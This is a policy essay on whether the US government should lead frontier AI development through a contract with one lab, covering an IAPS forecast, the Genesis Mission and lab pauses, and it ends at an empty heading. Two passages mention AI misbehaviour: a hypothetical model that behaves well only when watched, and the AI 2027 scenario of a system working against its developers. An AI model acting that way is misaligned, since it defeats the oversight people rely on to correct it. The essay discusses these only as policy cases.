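# Should the US Government Lead Frontier AI Development Through a Contract with One Private Lab?

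## What would a single-contractor project be, and how likely is one?

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually called frontier labs, build the most capable AI systems in the United States. They raise the money, decide when to start and stop training a model, and sell access to it. The federal government buys some of that access. Since 2024, some writers and advisers to Congress have argued that the government will, or should, lead the development of advanced AI itself, mainly because they expect such systems to determine the outcome of military competition with China.

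In a single-contractor project, one frontier lab would agree to build an advanced AI system for the US government. The government would decide when training starts and stops, and it would receive the finished model. The arrangement would be roughly like the Pentagon's with Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon does not own the company, but it orders its fighter jets, pays for their development and takes delivery. No such contract for AI is public. A few people have discussed the option, and one group of forecasters has estimated how likely it is.

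### A two-part test

Both the number and the definition come from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a May 2025 forecasting study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS calls a project government-led only if the government both decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model and acquires the final model, so that it also decides whether and how to deploy it.

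Start/stop authority here means formal power over when training begins and ends. The company can do all of the engineering, and officials need not choose the training data or follow the run from day to day. Acquisition means that the government has a copy of the model that it can deploy as it sees fit. Power to regulate how the company deploys its own copy is not enough. The company may also keep a copy and could in principle go on selling the model, which matters to any lab considering the contract.

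IAPS describes two arrangements that fall just short of a government-led project. In the first, a leading company sends the White House a daily report on its training run, and the president can order a halt but never does. The company then deploys the model itself. The government has acquired nothing, so it has not led the project. In the second, a law requires any company that trains a model with certain militarily important characteristics to hand over a copy, but officials play no part in the training. The government acquires a model but never controlled its development. A combination of the two arrangements could qualify, so the government could end up leading an AI project through a pair of regulations, without anyone announcing such a project.

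Today's government purchases of AI are far from being a single-contractor project. Agencies contract with frontier labs for the use of models, or for prototypes built on them. The lab decided on its own when to train the underlying model, and the agency gets access on agreed terms rather than a model it can deploy however it likes. Even the best-known dispute over such a contract, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, was about what the military may do with models the company had already trained.

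The oversight arrangements of late 2026 also fall short. In September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. After meeting with officials in December, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Common Dreams' opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complains that no American public authority has the legal power to halt frontier AI work before it becomes dangerous. That complaint comes from an advocate of licensing, but it fits the terms of the accord, under which the companies audit themselves with outside help and officials get neither the power to halt the work nor a copy of the model.

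The test also requires a definition of what the government is building. IAPS chose a threshold called AIR-10, which an AI system meets if it makes leading research teams ten times faster at work on algorithms and new model designs. Engineering large training runs and designing hardware do not count. In principle, an experiment could check whether a system meets the threshold. Teams would be randomly assigned to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the candidate system, and judges who did not know which was which would compare the output. IAPS concedes that nobody may ever run this experiment, in which case a panel of experts would have to judge. The threshold is precise enough to forecast but rather obscure, and several of the forecasters thought that officials might not notice when a lab crossed it.

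### Five forms, and a thin meaning of "voluntary"

IAPS divides government-led projects into five forms, which it designed so that every such project falls into exactly one.

| Form | Who builds the system |
|---|---|
| Consortium | Two or more labs, public or private, which the government coordinates in one project |
| Single contractor | One private lab, from beginning to end, under a contract it entered voluntarily |
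| Government lab | One lab that an agency mostly owns or that officials direct, from beginning to end |
| Nationalization | One private lab begins the work, and one government lab takes it over and completes it |
| Legal compulsion | One private lab, from beginning to end, because the government has used a legal power to force it |

IAPS defines a "project" as running from the start of the training run, through any later refinement of the model, until the system reaches AIR-10. If the government took over a company before that training run began, IAPS would classify the project as a government lab. The consortium is by far the broadest category, because involving any second lab is enough, whoever owns it. A contract with one company would therefore count as a consortium if a national laboratory did part of the development.

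A project counts as single-contractor only if the lab agrees to the contract rather than being legally forced to accept it. IAPS treats a contract as voluntary even if officials used soft power or other informal pressure to get the company to sign terms that favor the government. Legal compulsion begins only when the government uses an instrument such as Title I of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority, to make a company accept the contract in the first place. A lab that signed willingly and was later ordered under the same law to put the government's work ahead of everything else would still be a single contractor.

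This rule is workable for forecasters, who need to know how a question will resolve. But it means the single-contractor forecast covers both a company that wanted the contract and one that signed because it feared the consequences of refusing.

The contract could take several forms. The government might write a detailed specification and invite bids, as it does for aircraft, or it might enter a looser partnership in which it designs, and perhaps finances, the system with one company. Either would count as a single-contractor project if the government keeps its two powers.

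### Where the proposal came from

Most of the best-known early accounts of a government AI project involved several companies. *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level ability, would be under way by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that no startup could protect such a system from Chinese spies or command what would in effect be a weapon. He presented the project as what he expected the government to do once it took AGI seriously, though he plainly also thought it the least bad option.

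He expected the labs' relationship with the Defense Department to resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, and he doubted that researchers would become military employees. But he also expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), which would make the project a consortium under the IAPS definitions. The essay therefore supports the claim that the government may prefer private builders, but weakens the claim that it would settle for one of them.

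In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations in its annual report. MeriTalk reported that the top one was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The word "acquiring" matches half of the IAPS test. The commission stressed partnership with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy. A few months later Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described broad support in both parties for beating China and little intention in Washington of regulating the AI industry. A program that pays companies fits that combination better than one that commands them.

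*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, comes closest to a single-contractor project. According to IAPS's summary, the government enters a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and takes control of key decisions on training and deployment.

The government instead launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. President Trump established it on November 24, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes the effort as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The mission will use federal data to train "scientific foundation models" and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate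 research, and it will bring national laboratories together with companies and universities (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Energy (2025), which runs the mission, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Tech Policy Press reported that the order names six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and directs the energy secretary to build a shared computing platform.

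A year later, around 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and industry had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other contributions. The mission's consortium had about 70 members, up from about 40 in July. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* counted 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, and reported that teams usually keep ownership of what they invent, while the government gets rights to use it. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, described companies contributing in the hope of later revenue.

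The founding order for Genesis, the federal AI program, compares it to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis is still not a government-led frontier project. No lab has agreed under it to build an advanced general system to order and hand it over. Benson Pham's student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, similarly describes Genesis as a scientific platform of the government's laboratories that lacks a mechanism for bringing in the private sector's ability to scale. This is somewhat overstated, since the consortium has 70 members, but they lend computing and model access to other people's research, which is very different from building AIR-10 under federal direction. Pham proposes a national AGI consortium that must not pick commercial winners, so he too would bring in many firms.

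### The workshop and its numbers

IAPS convened eleven people for a three-hour online workshop to estimate how likely each form is. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, who between them had worked at places including the Defense Department, a national laboratory, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. IAPS had invited 26 people from a longlist of 82.

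The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, look at one another's answers and revise their own. IDEA does not require the group to agree, and IAPS thought that forcing a consensus on this question would give a false sense of certainty. After brief training in expressing uncertainty, each participant wrote down forecasts and reasons in private. The organizers then revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms, presented data on past technologies and opened a discussion. Afterward, participants gave their final forecasts, which IAPS averaged.

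Participants answered on the assumption that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. They did not estimate the chance of that happening, so finding an overall probability means multiplying their figures by that chance. A reader who puts that chance at 50%, for example, would halve each figure below to get the probability that the assumption holds and the government leads the project in that form.

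On average, participants gave a 34% probability that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10. Policy experts put it at 40% and forecasters at 28%. The 34% consists of 14% for a consortium, 9% for a single contractor, 4% for a government lab, 4% for nationalization and 3% for legal compulsion. A single contractor accounts for about a quarter of the total, slightly more than the two openly coercive forms, nationalization and legal compulsion, combined.

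The average 90% interval around the 34% ran from 11% to 61%. IAPS defined this interval as the range in which each participant thought an ideal forecaster's answer would fall, where an ideal forecaster is perfectly rational and has all the information one could gather. Participants therefore thought that better evidence could change their estimates a lot.

The discussion did not bring the participants closer together either. Their initial forecasts closely predicted their final ones (an R² of 0.9 on the main question, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The uncertainty comes from the question, not from the method of combining answers or from errors in arithmetic. IAPS tried three other statistical methods of combining the answers and found no dramatic differences. For seven of the eleven participants, the forecasts for the five forms summed exactly to the overall forecast. Three were off by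 one percentage point, and one was off by eight.

IAPS also asked participants who would primarily control a government-led project if one built the first AIR-10. They gave a 46% chance to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency and 54% to a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. Four participants reasoned that a security agency would house the project because national security would be the main motive for it, and three pointed to the Pentagon's large budget. In favor of civilian control, individual participants mentioned optics, the Energy Department's stronger computing infrastructure, and the risk that military control would exclude foreign nationals, on whom the leading labs depend. By these estimates, a lab with reservations about military work would face nearly even odds that its customer would be a defense or intelligence agency.

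### Why history suggested a higher figure

The data on past technologies suggested a figure well above 34%. IAPS had collected 35 American innovations, sorted them into five overlapping groups that each resemble AIR-10 in some way, and used the same two-part test to count how many in each group came from a government-led project.

| Group of past technologies | Share from government-led projects |
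|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Historically significant AI systems | 23% |

With all five groups weighted equally, IAPS's tool gave a 59% probability that a government-led project would produce AIR-10. The tool fits a simple regression that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the odds of government leadership, then predicts the result for a technology with those features. A plain average of the five shares would be about 52%. The prediction is imprecise because there are so few cases, and its 90% interval ran from 21% to 88%. IAPS found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project in this history, and it found no case of nationalization.

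Eight of the eleven participants wrote that the historical data had made them raise their overall forecast. They did not raise it by much, and the reasons they gave for doubting a government-led project help explain why. Four thought the government would rather support the private sector than replace it, either out of market principles or because it lacked expertise. Four thought that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a project in place. Three expected officials to acquire such a system only after a company had built it and its strategic importance was clear, which would not meet the test for a government-led project. One doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with frontier companies.

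These are mostly good reasons to think that AI differs from the atomic bomb or the early computer. When the government led those projects, it was not trying to overtake an industry that was already investing heavily in the same goal. One participant observed that government-led technology projects have become rarer since the Cold War. If that is right, a base rate that relies on older cases will be too high. Of the five groups, the AI group is the closest in subject and has the lowest share. But it mostly reflects a period when AI was cheaper and less important to the military, and participants who cited a particular group as their reason for raising their estimates mentioned the megaprojects most often.

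### The reasons for and against a single contractor

On the single contractor in particular, the participants' recorded reasons make a short list. In favor:

- Two participants argued that companies may want such a contract. The labs are trying to build AIR-10 already, so the work would not compromise their mission; the government would bring money, and perhaps some legal protection; a safety-focused lab would gain more say over the speed of development and the precautions; and a company might fear harsher treatment later if it refused now.
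- One participant argued from the government's side. Ideology and practicality may both lead officials to leave development in private hands while paying to speed it up, and one lab is easier to deal with than several.

Against:

- Two participants said that the government will not want to pick a winner while many companies are competitive. One participant offered a partial answer, that the chosen contractor could hire talent from the others.
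- One said that Congress would have to fund the contract, and Congress can be slow.
- One said that a private contractor will probably have weaker cybersecurity than a government lab.

One or two participants made each of these arguments. The counts record where an argument came from but don't measure its strength. IAPS also gives a single count of two for all the company motives combined, so it is unclear how many participants mentioned money, legal cover, influence over safety or fear of coercion. Participants wrote fewer and shorter comments on the individual forms than on the overall question. The worry about picking a winner probably had wider support than its two mentions suggest, since four participants gave it as a reason to expect a consortium.

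Nearly all of the listed reasons in favor explain why a lab would sign, while all of the objections concern what the government would have to choose, pay for or risk. If the participants were right, a lab would be fairly willing to sign and the government would be hesitant, so offering the lab better terms would do little to make the contract more likely.

### How far to trust a forecast from early 2025

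IAPS acknowledged that its method is weak. It knew of only two studies suggesting that Delphi forecasts can be accurate over decades, and one suggesting the same for individual top forecasters. That last study covered slow-moving political variables, unlike the control of frontier AI. IAPS also warned that the true uncertainty could be wider than its already wide intervals. The choice of threshold is another weakness. One participant expected labs to pass AIR-10 "without any government attention". If the government became involved later and contracted for the next, more powerful system, that would count as a miss in this forecast, even though it would be almost exactly what the proposal describes.

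The one outside figure available for comparison comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which in early 2025 put the chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI" at 13%, well below the workshop's 34%. Metaculus used a different threshold and did not apply the IAPS test, so we can't conclude from the gap that either estimate was wrong. The gap does show that 34% was not a cautious estimate by the standards of the time.

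The politics has changed since then. Three workshop participants had dismissed nationalization because the political climate did not support it. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and a few months earlier Adam Thierer had thought the general idea worth rebutting at length in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October Trump also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump says will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The November elections then left the Democrats with at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how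 the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which also reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

All this makes a larger government role more likely than it looked in early 2025, but it raises the likelihood of a single-contractor project much less. Wiblin expects the new Congress to pass laws that impose security requirements on the labs, tighten export controls, and perhaps require "kill switches", which could give the government part of a start/stop authority, depending on who controlled them. None of these measures involves the government taking delivery of a model. Trump, who can veto whatever Congress passes, opposes binding rules and has so far preferred voluntary commitments. The executive branch has put serious money into AI research through Genesis, but it has spread the work over hundreds of teams. Meanwhile, no single-contractor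 project has begun, which strengthens the objection that the government would start too late.

On this evidence alone, the workshop's total might go up a little, and the single contractor's quarter of it should probably shrink. But eleven people arrived at the original 9% in an afternoon, so it would be hard to defend 6% or 12% as a better estimate. The number can support only a rough ranking, in which a single-contractor project is less likely than a consortium and much less likely than continued private development. It is still likely enough that a lab or an official should know in advance what they would want from such a project.

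## Would a contract give a safety-focused lab more say over pace and precautions?

A safety-focused lab is one that says reducing severe risks from AI is a main purpose. Participants in the IAPS workshop listed more say over pace and precautions among such a lab's motives for wanting the government as a customer, but they didn't explain how a contract would provide it. The argument is much stronger for precautions than for pace, although the government's start/stop authority seems at first to rule out both.

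### How a contractor could gain influence

Officials would have the authority to stop a training run, but the lab's staff would choose the data, watch the measurements and run most of the tests for dangerous behavior. An official deciding whether to let a run continue would therefore depend on the lab's account of what the model can do and what has gone wrong with it.

As Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. Under a contract, the lab's staff would train the model, look inside it, and write the briefings that officials read before deciding whether to hold it back.

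The lab could also negotiate some rules before signing. It might ask that training stop automatically if the model fails an agreed test, that the next stage not begin until the model weights are better protected against theft, and that any official who overrules a safety warning do so in writing. An agency that wants this particular lab will probably agree to some of these terms, since the lab can still refuse to sign.

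Once the work was under way, the agency would depend on its contractor. A replacement would have to get security clearances for its staff, learn unfamiliar code and set up its own computing while the government believed it was racing China. This dependence would give officials a reason to grant the lab's moderate requests rather than let the relationship break down.

Government money could also help by making the lab less dependent on product launches. A lab that the government paid for research and testing would lose less by delaying a release. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, its main model, for about six months just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that this had "real commercial consequences". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as saying in October 2026 that the company probably gave up a large part of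 a lead of several months by holding back Claude Mythos, a later model, from February to June.

If the government is determined to hire one lab, a careful lab that declines leaves the job to a rival that may test less and tell officials less. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case. But a lab that would accept almost any terms to keep a rival out has little bargaining power, and the agency can infer this from the lab's public statements. The argument also applies only if the government is about to hire a lab, which the workshop participants thought unlikely.

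### Reasons that any lab would share

Careful or not, a lab might also want the contract for the money, the legal protection or the work itself.

Funding matters less to some labs than it did when the workshop met. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, on November 19, 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Federal money on a similar scale would still be attractive and would not come from shareholders who expect a return. But a lab with that much cash doesn't need a government contract to get through one delayed training run.

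A contract could protect the lab from liability for design defects, though nobody has tested this for AI. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a company that makes military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition would suit a safety-focused lab, since it rewards disclosure. The first is more of a problem, because the defense depends on officials having really made the design decision, so the lab's protection could weaken as it keeps more discretion over the design.

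Anthropic would also have to reconcile this motive with its public position. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei arguing that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation.

A safety-focused lab would be doing familiar work, but it also cares about what happens to the finished model, and it would have no say over how the government deployed its copy. Anthropic has already failed to get the Pentagon to accept its limits on military use.

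In March 2026, during the Anthropic dispute, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported. He added that he didn't know, and that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. The remark suggests that Altman does not reject a government project on principle, but it leaves unclear which form he had in mind. The journalist Casey Newton, whom Futurism also quoted, thought Altman did not want the government to nationalize the AI companies, at least not yet.

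OpenAI has since taken a position that fits poorly with a contract for one lab. On November 30, its *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed an industry in which many companies can succeed and rejected a race with a single winner. OpenAI might still accept the contract if an agency offered it, but would presumably object if it went to Anthropic.

### Who can order a pause?

The test of the influence argument is a case where the lab and the agency disagree. Suppose that halfway through training, the lab's researchers find signs that the model behaves well only when it can tell they are watching. They want to pause for three months to find out why. The agency agrees that the evidence is worrying but refuses because it thinks a Chinese lab is close behind.

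Under the IAPS definition, that settles the matter formally. The lab can still try several things.

The lab can take its evidence higher, to the head of the agency, the White House or the congressional committees that oversee the project. This uses up some goodwill and takes several weeks, during which the training continues. The lab knows the model better than anyone, which helps its case. But officials also know that it favored going slower before the project began, so they may discount a warning they expected to hear. They might find a request to stop more convincing from a lab with no reputation for caution.

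A contract could include a halt condition, under which training stops if the model fails a certain test. The lab could then cite a failed test as grounds for stopping, but the agency may waive the condition or order a change to the work. Federal contracts usually let the agency order changes within the general scope of the work, and the standard disputes clause requires the lab to keep working during a dispute. The lab may later win money but normally not a halt, and a question that matters for only three months will be moot long before a court answers it. A halt condition therefore helps only if the parties have negotiated around these defaults, for instance by requiring a second, independent official to approve a restart.

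If the lab **stops work anyway**, the agency could terminate the contract for default and try to charge the lab for the extra cost of having someone else finish. How far the lab can push depends on how long it would take to replace. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind and would need two months to take over. Changing contractors would then delay the agency by about five months, so it would do better to concede the three-month pause. But if the agency has the right to a copy of the half-trained model, it can give that copy to the rival and eliminate most of the three-month gap. Replacement would then take about two months, which is faster than waiting. These figures are invented, but the gap between rivals is realistic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are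 rarely more than a few months apart.

**The lab could warn that its staff might leave.** IAPS recorded one workshop comment that employees might resign in protest if the government nationalized their company, and another that they might move to a different firm if it compelled the work. A contractor's researchers could do the same. The threat is serious because a replacement contractor would want to hire many of them. But if they leave, the project loses the staff most worried about safety, and fewer people inside will support the next warning.

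A company can easily go public with safety concerns about its own product. On a defense project, much of the evidence would be classified, so an employee who disclosed it could lose their clearance or go to prison, and the lab would probably lose the contract.

The lab could also slow down without saying so, by running more tests than it needs or taking longer over repairs. This would be easy because the lab controls the day-to-day work, but misleading the government about the reasons for a delay would risk legal trouble and ruin the trust on which the lab's advice depends. A testing period written into the schedule at the start would openly allow some of the same extra time.

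If the lab asked to stop a training run, I think it might get a few weeks and some extra tests, but three months would be unlikely. It would have more success with requests that don't stop the run. It can often include more monitoring, stronger security around the weights or more researchers checking the model's internal workings as part of the work, if the budget allows.

The lab can't fix this by negotiating a veto. If the project needed the company's consent to continue, the government would no longer decide when development stops and starts, so the project wouldn't meet the definition of government-led. Some lab might still prefer such a contract, but an agency that wanted control would have little reason to sign it.

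The government's motive for the project makes the conflict more likely. IAPS suggests that officials may step in because private companies are developing military or strategic capabilities too slowly for the government's purposes. An agency that pays to speed up the work is unlikely to accept a slower schedule.

However, the disagreement may be narrower than this suggests. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and a defense official could agree about China but disagree about a six-week delay or a stricter test, and a contractor can sometimes win arguments of that size.

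### Two cases from the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb program of the Second World War is a good example of a contractor shaping precautions. In late 1942, the chemical company DuPont reluctantly agreed to design, build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. It took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs, and the government agreed to cover its losses from the hazards of the work.

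Physicists at the University of Chicago had designed a reactor with about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers enlarged the design to 2,004 to leave a margin for unforeseen problems. Some of the physicists thought the company slow and overcautious. When the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, it ran for some hours and then lost power, because xenon produced by the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that sustained it. Operators overcame the problem by loading fuel into the extra channels. With the smaller design, the government would have faced a serious delay.

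This supports the idea that a contractor with practical expertise can insist on a precaution that outside scientists consider excessive. But the margin served the Army's own goal of getting plutonium as soon as possible, because it protected the schedule against a technical failure. DuPont wasn't asking the Army to wait on the grounds that the product might be too dangerous. An AI lab could expect similar success with precautions that make the training run more likely to work, such as saving earlier versions of the model so engineers can go back to them, but less success with a pause that mostly benefits people outside the project.

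DuPont's bargaining position was also unusual because it didn't much want the job. It left Hanford after the war, and General Electric took over the plant in 1946. The government could replace its contractor once the wartime deadline had passed.

The scientists who tried to influence how the government would use the bomb had much less success. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, signed the Franck Report. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to a nuclear arms race, and it proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

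Franck had joined the project on the condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to a senior policymaker. He took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. By then a committee advising Stimson had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. In mid-June a panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

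Franck had negotiated in advance for a chance to be heard, as a safety-focused lab might, but it didn't help him. This was partly because the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its essential work by then, so the Army no longer needed much from it. An AI contractor would be in the same position once it had delivered a trained model. The scientists with the best access, those on the Oppenheimer panel, also did not share the Franck committee's view, so access promotes caution only if the people who have it still favor caution when the decision is made.

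A lab arguing over the length of a safety test would have an easier task than Franck's group did. Franck's group worked for a university laboratory, lacked the bargaining power of a large company, and challenged a military decision in the middle of a war.

### A committee in fiction

A joint committee might give the lab more power than an adviser has, but less than a veto. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such a committee. A fictional company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced AI system may be working against its developers' wishes, and an insider leaks the evidence to the press. The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an oversight committee that includes both officials and company leaders.

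The committee must decide whether to go on using the suspect system or to slow down and investigate. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and China is close behind. The scenario has two endings, one for each decision, with drastically different consequences for humanity.

The scenario is fiction and can't be used to prove how a real committee would vote, but it illustrates a weakness in the influence argument. Company leaders on such a committee have their own reasons to stay ahead, and they may side with impatient officials against their own safety researchers. The lab would then have plenty of say, but very little of it would belong to the people whose caution justified the contract. In the story, the public learns of the danger because someone breaks the rules, which would be much riskier in a classified project.

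### Slowing down without a contract

A lab can also slow down without a contract, and by late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had done so several times. After security incidents came to light in July, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Nolan 2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models the same month.

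On November 30, both companies published new statements. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to make the weights more secure and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. According to WPXI, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work had not progressed enough by January.

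Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a new frontier model, during which its staff will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. The company says it has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

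OpenAI announced no new delay, but it proposed that society limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, and that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced. To measure progress, OpenAI favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it has begun to publish its own figures. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that the plan relies on agreement among the labs and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

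Anthropic's delay weakens the claim that a lab needs a contract to be able to act cautiously. No agency had to approve the delay, and investors did not seem to mind it. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The delay may not have caused the rise, since Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

The six-week delay may put Anthropic at a disadvantage later. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

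It is harder to tell how much the delay achieved. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can verify the new one, that the company decides for itself when the safety work is good enough, and that it kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The prospectus partly answers the first complaint. In October it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a company that lies to investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties. But this is evidence only that the delay happened, and readers still have to take Anthropic's word for what it did with the time.

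Independent evaluators inside the company could fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators the kind of access employees have. thezvi argues that the labs have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A contract would do better if it gave agency staff a right to inspect the work, because the agency could then at least confirm that training had stopped.

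The 14-day rule seems likely to cause only a modest delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a simulation of accelerating AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. One simulation can't settle the matter, but both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down.

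The more basic problem is that one lab's delay does not oblige its rivals to wait. If a competitor is nine weeks behind, a lab that waits six weeks has three weeks of its lead left, and a second delay of the same length puts the competitor in front. Something like this happened to Anthropic when it waited to release its first Claude and OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI worries about its rivals too, saying that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

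Amodei replies with what he calls the "Race to the Top". A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits who care about it, and competitors copy it to hire the same people. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is a plausible way to spread safety tests or better reporting, which a competitor can adopt with little disadvantage. It is a less plausible way to spread delays, because a competitor gains most from another company's delay by not delaying too.

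Besides leading by example, Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outside bodies test models and block dangerous ones, and that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Such a law would give the government part of the authority it would have under a single-contractor project. An agency with full start/stop authority could make a lab go faster or slower than it wants to, while a regulator that can only block training could only slow it down.

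A single contract would not bind the contractor's rivals either, unless the government also restrained them. Meanwhile, the contractor could no longer delay its own training without asking anyone, as Anthropic did in November. A safety-focused lab that can still set its own schedule would be giving up a lot for better access to officials. The trade looks better if the government has firmly decided to hire one lab and the likely alternative is careless, because the government will then control the schedule whichever lab signs.

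## Does signing early protect a lab from coercion later?

A lab that dislikes the government's offer might still accept it for fear of being coerced later. The argument is that officials who can't get a frontier system by agreement will get it some other way, and that they will treat a lab that cooperated from the start less harshly than one they had to force.

The fear of coercion became easier to take seriously in March 2026, when the Pentagon barred Anthropic's models from its systems after a dispute over contract terms. But signing early had not protected Anthropic, which, according to the National Law Review, had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks.

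Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a software company that sells heavily to the military, gave the bluntest version of the warning that same month. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a technology summit in Washington that if Silicon Valley expected to take away everyone's white-collar jobs and "screw the military", its technology would be nationalized. In June he predicted full nationalization within two years and said that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for 50% public ownership of AI companies would soon look moderate, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026).

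Karp has a commercial interest in technology companies working with the Pentagon, though he could still be right. He warns of two causes of nationalization, lost jobs and disloyalty to the military, but a defense contract addresses only the second. If voters turn against the labs because of unemployment, Congress would have little reason to spare the one lab with a government contract, and might well start with it.

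### The price of protection

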